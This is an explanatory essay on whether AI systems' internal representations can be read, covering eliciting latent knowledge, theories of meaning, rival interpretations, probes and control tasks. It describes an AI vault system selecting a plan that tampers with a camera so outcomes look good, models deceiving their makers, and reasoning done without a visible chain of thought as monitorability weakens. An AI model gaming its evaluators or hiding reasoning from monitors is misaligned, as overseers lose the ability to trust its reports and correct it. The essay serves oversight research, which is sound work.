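# Whether the internal representations of AI systems can be read directly, and why such attempts may not succeed

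## The question, and the parts of an AI system it concerns

A trained AI system stores its information about the world as long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such systems work internally, try to work out from those numbers what the system represents as true, so that people don't have to rely only on its outputs. Nobody yet knows how much they can learn this way. The answer matters for AI safety because an output can look fine even when there is a problem it doesn't show.

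The standard illustration, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), is a story about a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and moving parts are too complicated for a person to operate. An AI system runs the building instead. At its core is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many sequences of actions and picks one whose predicted video scores well.

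Some of those sequences keep thieves out. In others, the diamond is lost but the camera still shows one, for instance because a thief has put a picture of it in front of the lens. The video looks the same in both cases, so people give it the same score. Since the search uses only this score, it could select a plan that tampers with the camera even though nobody intended it.

Yet the predictor seems to contain the missing fact. It correctly forecast what the camera would show after the tampering, and Christiano and colleagues argue that it could hardly have done so unless the tampering figured somewhere in its computation. They use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a system has and uses but does not report. The vault's owner wants to learn from it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. This is a question about the room, and it involves no theory of what the machine wants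 or whether it lies.

Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras, perhaps with some watching the others, is a sensible remedy, but they do not want to depend on it. It may stop working once the plans become sophisticated enough, and they think it is needlessly dangerous to keep adding sensors to defend against the same system that guards the diamond.

### From the world to the output

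A chain of causes connects the diamond to the predicted video. Light from the room reaches a sensor, the sensor produces an input, and the model computes on that input to produce an output.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in the same way, with data collection in place of the camera. Somebody writes about an event, and the text ends up on the internet. A developer's software then copies the text, filters it and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Any causal path between the world and the system is a channel, including the prompt that a user types and the output that a user reads. The system cannot detect a fact that leaves no trace in any channel, just as the camera in the paper's drawing of the vault never sees the wall it hangs on.

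The model turns each token into a list of numbers and processes these lists in stages called layers. Each layer combines the lists from the layer before, using multiplication, addition and a few other simple operations, and passes new lists on. The multipliers, called weights, are set during training and then stay fixed. The list that a layer computes for one token is called an activation, or activation vector, and it changes with the input.

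Activations in large models have thousands of entries, but four are enough to show the idea. Suppose that one layer of the vault's predictor computes these:

| Situation | Activation |
|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal, clear view | (1.0, 0.2, 0.0, 0.5) |
| Diamond stolen, picture in front of the lens | (1.0, 0.2, 2.0, 0.5) |

The first entry is high whenever the lens will receive an image of a diamond, and the third is high whenever something blocks the lens. Real activations are rarely this simple, and a concept often corresponds to a pattern across many entries instead of a single one.

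The last layer's activation determines the output. In the vault example, the output is a video. A language model does next-token prediction, which means it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. After the words "The diamond is in the", a model might give "vault" a probability of 0.6 and "bag" 0.1, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. During training, the model makes a prediction at each position in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probabilities of the tokens that came next in the text. When somebody uses the model, software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

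So training favours good predictions of what will come through the channel, which may differ from true statements about the diamond. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a strong predictor must still have some model of the world behind the text, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. They expect this model to cover a writer's immediate environment in more detail than distant matters. They present this as a hypothesis and list alternatives, including that a language model is just a loose collection of heuristics.

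### Present, used, or taken as true

To say that the model believes something is blocking the lens is to make three claims: that the information is present in the activation, that the system uses it, and that the system treats it as true. Each claim needs its own evidence, and finding the value 2.0 in the third place is not enough to establish all three.

Information is present in an activation if an observer could use the activation alone to distinguish the two situations, as anyone can with the table above. Language models meet this weak condition for many kinds of information. *What do your logits know? (2026)* reviews work in which researchers recovered far more from activations than is evident from the models' next-token predictions, including the grammatical structure of sentences and, in some cases where a model had made up a wrong answer, the right answer.

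Whether information in an activation is used depends on what the later layers do with it. Suppose the next step computes a score for "the camera will show a diamond" by multiplying the four entries by 3, 1, 0 and 2 and adding the results. The clear view gives 3.0 + 0.2 + 0.0 + 1.0 = 4.2. The blocked view also gives 4.2, because the third multiplier is zero. Anyone inspecting the activation could detect the thief, but this step does not use the difference. If the third multiplier were −1, the score for the blocked view would fall to 2.2, and the step would be using the information.

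This fits the argument that the predictor must have inferred the tampering. An earlier layer may have needed the information that the lens was blocked to calculate which image would reach the camera, while later layers need only the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls information "leftover" when it remains from earlier processing and later computation never uses it.

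Neuroscientists encountered the same gap before AI researchers did. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments on human vision in which the category of a seen object could be recovered from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. They note that language models can also encode linguistic properties that their training task never required, and that the ease of recovering a property does not reliably indicate how much the model's behaviour depends on it. Researchers usually test for this dependence by removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

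A system may use information without treating it as true. A model writing a heist novel has to keep track of the blocked lens from one page to the next, even though the lens and the vault are fictional. Role-play raises the same problem, which Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to measure in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had language models speak as historical figures such as Darwin, and looked at claims that those figures would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. From the activations they computed a truth score, scaled so that each model's false statements average 0 and its true statements average 1.

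After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per figure, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave the character's identity in about 98 percent of its answers to questions about who it was. But the truth score of the period's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. A different kind of training, known to make models broadly malicious, raised the truth score of statements that denied historical atrocities or praised their perpetrators by 0.28. When challenged, the model trained this way stood by false claims 56 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the role-players. Both models asserted falsehoods, but only the second seemed to change much internally. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their score may track something related to truth rather than truth itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

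*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's beliefs, if that is the right word, depend on context far more than those of people or animals, and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a part. If a researcher tells a model that a thief has blocked the camera and the activations shift, the model may have updated its picture of the world, or it may have started a story about a thief. Only the first would be useful to the owner of the vault.

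### Reading the state or controlling the channels

Christiano and colleagues want to read the state. If the owner could get an honest answer from the predictor about the pedestal, the owner could reject every plan that loses the diamond and still keep the powerful search. Their report explores how to train an additional component to give such answers, which is also a hard problem.

Developers can inspect every number in an AI system, but that does not mean they can interpret the numbers, because training produced them and no engineer chose them to mean anything in particular. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of their book. They are replying to a view they have heard from many people in the industry, including a handful of laboratory leaders, that reading the state should be easy and an AI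 therefore could not deceive its makers. The argument seems right that access is not enough, but it leaves open how much interpretation researchers can add.

The alternative is to leave the state unread and control the channels instead: the training data, the prompts, the sensors, and the outputs people act on. Hubinger and colleagues compared the two strategies in 2023. They agreed that anyone who uses a predictor's forecasts to choose plans directly would probably need access to its latent knowledge to some degree. But predictors have other uses, and they asked whether any of these could be both safe and competitive without that access. By "competitive" they meant, roughly, not much harder to build than the alternatives and able to do the work that matters.

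Their main proposal is to have the model predict useful work by people. A user might supply evidence that a researcher has started a project and ask what an observer would see of it a year later. To answer, the model has to infer what happened during that year. No procedure searches for the plan that looks best on camera, though people can still fool themselves. When the group prompted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with the heading of a technical report presenting a full solution to AI alignment, the model produced a purported solution. The group could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt. A user can have such a system suppose that the camera shows a diamond, but not that the vault contains one, because the user can supply only what the model could observe through its channels.

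This second strategy also depends on a claim about the inside of the model. Hubinger and colleagues write that if people know only that a model was trained on a prediction task, they can do nothing safely with it, because it might behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs. Their approach requires the model to actually be a predictor and not, for example, an agent pretending to be one. Tools for looking inside the model could help check this. Hubinger and colleagues would be "particularly excited" by more powerful tools that let people intervene directly in a model's understanding of the world. A user could then stipulate, for example, that no other AIs exist, instead of hinting at it through a prompt. They do not think their approach strictly requires such tools.

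### Reasoning that models do not write down

Since late 2024, developers have had a partial substitute for reading a model's activations, which is to read its chain of thought, the notes it writes as it works. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that models get further by writing down intermediate results and taking them in again as input, much as people use scratch paper. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantified the limit as the length of the longest computation that a network can carry out without an interpretable intermediate step. Any longer computation has to pass through the chain of thought.

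However, models can now do more without the notes. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, without letting them write any reasoning before they answered. For each model, they estimated how long a person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year. They projected that it would reach about seven minutes by 2028.

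OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to have passed that mark by September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's time horizon without chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. This estimate is rough. Astra scored 98 percent or better on ten of the test sets, so the testers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. The raw scores are more certain. Accuracy rose from 63 percent for GPT-5.5 to 100 percent for Astra on a task that requires following a chain of lookups, and from 28 to 92 percent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Ward and colleagues stress that such measurements show how much reasoning a model could do unseen, and are not evidence that models are hiding any.

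Part of the change may come from the design of the models. Hashim cites a press report that OpenAI built Astra with "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean that much of its longer reasoning still has to go through text. Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better next-token prediction and some changes of architecture both improve reasoning without written steps, and that written reasoning will probably become a weaker guide as models scale. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, sees a similar trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence &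 Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

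## What makes an internal state say something about the world

Suppose a researcher finds the value 2.0 in the third place of the vault predictor's activation and reads it as "the lens is blocked". That reading can be right or wrong only if the number has a meaning, and nobody gave it one. It could stand for "the lens is blocked", "the picture will stop changing" or "a thief has been here", since these tend to occur together. Philosophers have argued for decades about what determines the meaning of brain states. Without an answer for networks, there may be no correct reading of the number.

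### Four accounts of meaning

On the simplest account, which the philosopher Fred Dretske developed, an internal state represents what it reliably correlates with. Some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge of a certain orientation is in view, and so they represent such edges. Researchers use the same reasoning when they call a unit that fires at pictures of cats a cat unit. But every state correlates with many things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. In the training photographs, a state that tracked fingers also tracked fish. A crude correlation account also leaves no room for error, because if a state represents whatever sets it off, it cannot be wrong when a photograph of bare fingers sets it off.

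According to Ruth Millikan's theory, teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on what it is for. In an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), whether a mental state represents a goldfinch depends on the function of the system that produced it. If that function is to detect goldfinches, a state triggered by a yellow leaf still means "goldfinch" and is therefore mistaken. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that Dretske's later theory also tied content to function, because function separates the correlations that fix meaning from the accidental ones.

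In Millikan's classic version, functions come from evolutionary history. One objection is that "Swampman", an imaginary creature physically identical to an ordinary person but with no past, would then seem to have thoughts about nothing. Language models did not evolve either, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* replies that training is also a selection process and that the difference from evolution does not matter here. Even so, *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports a worry that history and behaviour together leave content indeterminate. The vault example shows why, since training favoured accurate video forecasts and a state could have helped by tracking either the lens or the coming pixels.

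A state may also get its meaning from how the system uses it in reasoning and action. For example, a state could mean addition because the system produces 5 when it combines that state with 2 and 3. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) thinks that correlation works well for perception, but that use works better for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. But use doesn't fully settle what a state means either, because the same use would fit a rule that matches addition on every sum the system will ever encounter and differs on others.

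Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett argued instead that an observer ascribes whichever beliefs and desires, taken together, make the best sense of what the whole system does. People predict a chess program's moves, for instance, by supposing that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adopts a working version of this view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that supposing it does helps predict its behaviour. An explicit internal representation may then be sufficient for belief but is not necessary, so researchers could be right to ascribe a belief even if they searched every activation and found nothing that corresponds to it.

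Many philosophers now combine these ideas. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, hold that a state represents something only if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state could be wrong.

On the most popular theories, content also depends on the system's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. The word "water" there refers to that other liquid, even when the speaker's brain matches that of someone on Earth. Likewise, two identical predictors could compute identical activations while one's camera is pointed at a diamond and the other's at a glass copy. A researcher would need to know what the camera is pointed at to know what the activations are about. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter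 such facts where they are available, and otherwise settling for descriptions that don't depend on them, such as "the clear liquid around here".

### From representing to believing

Even if the third entry had a meaning, it would not be a belief. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition is not enough, because a system that represents "the diamond is gone" might hold it as a judgment about the room, as a goal, or as an assumption made for the sake of argument.

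Chalmers therefore proposes "propositional interpretability", the search for a system's attitudes towards propositions. The long-term target is a "thought log", a running record of these attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgment with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. No one has a broad and reliable method for producing such a log, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. The work can proceed without settling whether machines have minds. Chalmers holds that even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70, in a sense of those words that is useful for explaining what it does.

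For belief in particular, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal state would have to be like for the word to be helpful. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside for a mark that separates sentences the model takes as true from those it takes as false. They set four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

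- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings fit together. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. The method should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
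- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it produces its output. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model might start recommending a newspaper for a walk in the rain.

The accuracy requirement has a precedent in Davidson's argument that an interpreter must assume a speaker is right about most obvious things in order to interpret them at all. But accuracy alone is too weak a test, because many other properties coincide with truth on any set of well-settled facts, including "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined other researchers' probes, small classifiers trained on activations to detect a model's beliefs. The probes' accuracy on a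 set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once negated sentences were added. Coherence alone is also too weak, since "believed by most Westerners" can form a fairly consistent pattern.

Uniformity probably matters most to the vault's owner. Researchers can check a method's accuracy only where they already know the answer, and the owner wants an answer that nobody knows. A uniform representation would let researchers test the method on cities and then apply it to the pedestal. The evidence is discouraging, though Herrmann and Levinstein call it weak. They cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the pattern that marked truth differed even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. They also present uniformity as a practical requirement. A model might track the truth piecemeal and have beliefs in a sense, but people would struggle to read them.

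### Twenty-four dictionaries

The conditions must rule out many interpretations, because interpretations are easy to construct. Suppose the predictor has only four internal states, each a pair of entries that are 0 or 1, and the vault can be in only four situations. In the first two, the lens is clear and the diamond is either on the pedestal or stolen. In the third, the diamond is on the pedestal but a blank card covers the lens. In the fourth, the diamond is stolen and a picture of it covers the lens. A dictionary pairs each state with a different situation, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible dictionaries.

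Any decoder that can store a four-row table can use any of these dictionaries. They all produce sensible sentences about diamonds and lenses, so sensible output is no evidence that a dictionary is right. If people supply the answers the decoder must match, a flexible enough decoder will also match their mistakes.

Now suppose that someone visits the vault twice while the lens is clear, once with the diamond there and once after a theft, and notes the predictor's state each time. That settles two rows and leaves two dictionaries:

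| Internal state | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | On the pedestal, lens clear | On the pedestal, lens clear |
| (1, 0) | Stolen, lens clear | Stolen, lens clear |
| (0, 1) | On the pedestal, blank card over lens | Stolen, picture over lens |
| (1, 1) | Stolen, picture over lens | On the pedestal, blank card over lens |

The first entry in dictionary A records whether the diamond is in the room, while the first entry in dictionary B records whether a diamond appears on the screen. In both dictionaries, the second entry records whether something covers the lens. The two visits could not distinguish A from B because, whenever the lens is clear, a diamond appears on the screen exactly when the diamond is in the room.

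Neither dictionary is simpler than the other, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them. Under each, every entry gives the answer to one plain yes-or-no question. The same is true of all 24 dictionaries if the permitted questions are whether the diamond is there, whether something covers the lens, and whether the screen shows a diamond. Restricting the questions to the first two cuts the 24 to 8, and together with the two visits this leaves only A. But the restriction is justified only if the network keeps track of rooms and not of screens, which is what the owner wanted to find out.

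How the predictor uses a state is better evidence for choosing between dictionaries A and B. Researchers can force the predictor into state (1, 1) and look at the video it forecasts. If A is right, a picture covers the lens, so the video should show a diamond. If B is right, the video should show no diamond. Assuming that the predictor is competent, its forecast rules out one of the dictionaries.

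New cases can still show that the remaining dictionary is wrong. If a thief leaves a glass copy on the pedestal and the state is again (0, 0), then the translation "on the pedestal" was too strong, and "something that looks like a diamond is on the pedestal" fits better. Only one of the 24 dictionaries fit every situation on the researcher's list, but the list did not include glass copies.

### How many explanations fit one network

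Real networks allow far more rival interpretations, and researchers have counted them in networks small enough to search. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. (The vault follows the same rule, since the screen shows a diamond if exactly one of "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "something covers the lens" is true.) They then asked how the network computes XOR, using the standards interpretability researchers commonly apply.

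One approach is to look first for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs on its own, and then work out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that perfectly reproduced the network's behaviour. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates such as AND and OR, or about 45,500 in total, even after they excluded trivial variants that merely swap 0 and 1. The other approach is to start with a candidate algorithm and search for it in the activations. They tried only two candidates and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Most of these explanations are incompatible because they involve different steps or put the same steps in different places.

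As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which must use the same neurons for many tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

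Causal tests are less strict than the vault example suggests. Many of them rest on a theory called causal abstraction, under which a network runs an algorithm if the two respond alike to matching changes. For example, an algorithm might receive four objects, check whether the first two are the same, check whether the last two are the same, and then compare the answers. To test whether a network runs this algorithm, researchers run the network on two inputs. They copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the answer about the first two objects from one run into the other, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which it does.

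Researchers still have to decide, however, which part of the activation to copy. A network usually spreads a variable over many neurons, so they first apply a mathematical map to the activation and then swap parts of the result. Most use linear maps, which amount to rotating the space of activations, though the theory does not require the maps to be linear. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where a network represents each variable. To establish that, researchers also need a condition that ties each concept to its own block of coordinates.

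Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network's internal states and an algorithm's steps can be as complicated as one likes, any network that solves a task can be mapped so that it perfectly runs any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other technical conditions, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable in practice.

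Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and a language model has to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm keeps track of the order of the names. They tested Pythia models, a family of open language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the larger ones learn the task. With flexible non-linear maps, the accuracy reached 100 percent even on models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the map must have supplied the solution. On the task with four objects, the most complex map scored over 80 percent on a small random network.

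Two results suggest that using linear maps could help. Linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's real performance much more closely than flexible maps did as the model learned the task. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed. They admit that they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, and researchers disagree about how safe that preference is. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly a variable shown to have a causal role.

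In reply to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, "every neural network implements every algorithm". They see it as a stronger version of an argument that Putnam and John Searle made decades ago, that on a loose enough definition physical objects count as running programs far too easily. They would keep the definition, but they argue that a mapping explains something only if it helps to predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If the child is using the algorithm for comparing pairs, the child should also be able to do this with arrows pointing up and down. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

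Prediction also matters for the idea of error. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects are the same, except for one pair. It may represent sameness and get that pair wrong, or it may represent "the same, or this particular pair" and never be wrong. The second description fits the network's behaviour perfectly, but an interpreter who always chose the closest fit could never find that a system was mistaken. Geiger and colleagues suggest there may be good reason to prefer the first description, which is simpler and likely to be more useful for prediction.

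### The same problem in people

The same problems arise for brains. Geiger and colleagues imagine scientists who can record and alter every detail of a working brain, and note that many authors have thought these scientists would still be far from understanding it. The scientists would have to decide which patterns count as representations, and triviality arguments would apply there too. Sharkey and colleagues add that even if language models wrote just as people do, this would not explain the models, because nobody has a mechanistic understanding of how people write.

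People nevertheless understand one another well enough to make appointments and catch each other lying, and they did so for millennia without access to brains. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that human beliefs are also imperfectly coherent, but coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful, and they require no more than that of language models. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two standard formulations that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Similarly, if several explanations of a network all predict its behaviour and allow people to control it, one could argue that it hardly matters which is correct.

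This seems a good reply to the claim that there is nothing in a network to read, but it gives less reason to trust any particular reading. People interpret each other against a background of shared evolution and culture, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that this background is missing with language models. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned to use Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Hardly anyone would add that way, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

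It also matters where the rival interpretations disagree. An engineer can use either formulation of mechanics and get the same answers. Dictionaries A and B agree while the lens is clear but give opposite answers about the diamond once something covers the lens, so the owner cannot treat the choice as a matter of taste.

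## Classifiers trained on activations

Researchers can read activations without interpreting them by hand. They collect examples where they already know the answer to a question and train a classifier, called a probe, to predict that answer from the model's activations. They then apply the probe to new examples. There are probes for grammar, the truth of statements, the positions of pieces in a game, and whether a model treats its situation as a test. Many of them work well, but it is harder to say what a working probe shows about the network and whether people could rely on it.

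### Fitting and scoring a probe

Take the question of whether something covers the vault's lens. A researcher collects footage from many occasions and labels it 1 if the lens was covered and 0 if it was clear. The researcher then runs the predictor on each piece of footage and records the activation h at one layer. The probe turns an activation into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

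To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each entry of h by the corresponding weight in w and adds up the results. b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

Fitting starts with all the weights at zero, so every recording gets p = 0.5. For each recording, the procedure multiplies the activation by the error, which is the label minus p, and adds the result to the weights. The covered lens from the earlier example has the activation (1.0, 0.2, 2.0, 0.5) and an error of +0.5. The clear lens has (1.0, 0.2, 0.0, 0.5) and an error of −0.5. The entries that the two activations share cancel out, so after one step the weights are (0, 0, 1, 0).

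Suppose that after many training steps on a larger collection, the probe's weights settle at (0, 0, 3, 0), with b = −3. The probe outputs σ(−3) = 0.05 for the clear lens and σ(3) = 0.95 for the covered lens. For a new recording with the activation (0.4, 0.9, 1.4, 0.1), it outputs σ(1.2) = 0.77, so it classifies the lens as covered. The predictor's weights stay fixed throughout.

Researchers score a probe on recordings they left out of the fitting. This is essential because a probe for activations with 4,096 entries has 4,097 adjustable numbers, generally enough to fit any labelling of 4,097 recordings, even a random one.

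Accuracy depends on where the researcher puts the cutoff between "covered" and "clear". A common alternative is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three covered recordings score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clear ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a covered recording with a clear one, and the covered recording scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 0.89. With a cutoff of 0.5, four of the six classifications are right. If something pushed all six scores above 0.5 without changing their order, the probe would classify every recording as covered and its accuracy would fall to 50 percent, but the AUC would still be 0.89.

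### Control tasks

Even on new recordings, a probe can score highly mostly because of what it learned from the labels. Suppose that the vault has three cameras, and that three entries of the activation record which camera took the footage. A researcher flips a coin for each camera and labels all of its footage accordingly, say "covered", "clear" and "covered". A probe with the weights (3, −3, 3) and b = 0 gives 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95, so it classifies all new footage from these cameras correctly, although the labels are meaningless. The probe took only the camera's identity from the network and learned which label went with each camera. If one camera was never covered in the real data, a probe could classify that camera's footage correctly just by identifying the camera.

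*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) turned this into a standard check. Other researchers had reported that probes could read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Hewitt and Liang gave each English word a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained probes on these labels too. A linear probe, the kind described above, scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the more flexible one. The flexible probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real labels is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

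Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Classifiers trained on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those trained on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes the word easier to identify.

These random labels have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has to be one or the other in the control task. This makes the control a test of pure memorisation, unlike any natural language task. Researchers now often design the control around the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success from states at different positions in a model's reasoning.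 Success rates vary by position, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on networks trained to track parity (whether a count is odd or even) were right at least 99.97 percent of the time, while probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed at 50 percent. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about parity, but it doesn't show whether the networks use that information.

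### Maps, dates and game boards

Some of the best-known probes seemed to show that a network trained only on sequences can build a model of whatever produced them. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network was never given the board, but probes could be used to identify from its activations which squares were empty and which held black or white discs. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different position, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit that position.

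Kenneth Li and colleagues needed probes with an extra layer to read the board state from a model trained on Othello moves. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes were enough if the labels marked discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white. So a probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. Adam Karvonen reported similar results for chess in 2024.

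In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark applied the method to real places and people. They gave Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, the names of places and historical figures, and fitted linear probes that output a number instead of a probability. They scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect score is 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 for latitude and longitude and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model".

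Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a simpler explanation, that neighbouring places appear in text with similar words about language, culture and weather. A static word embedding captures such associations by giving each word one fixed list of numbers, based on which words tend to occur near it. The word "sharp" therefore has the same list in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz averaged the lists for the words in each name, without running the names through a network, and fitted the same kind of probe to these averages, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 39,585 places and 37,539 people. Across three sets of embeddings, R² was still 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

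A name like "Paris" can refer to several places, which puts averaged word lists at a disadvantage. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed list for each Wikipedia article. The table compares the methods on the places and people that have such a list:

| Source of the numbers | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
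|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the words in a name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one list per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia 2.8B, activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama 2 7B, activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The fixed lists match Pythia on places and come close to Llama 2 on dates when judged by R². But Pythia's error in kilometres is half that of Wikipedia2Vec, so language models do seem to hold some extra information about places.

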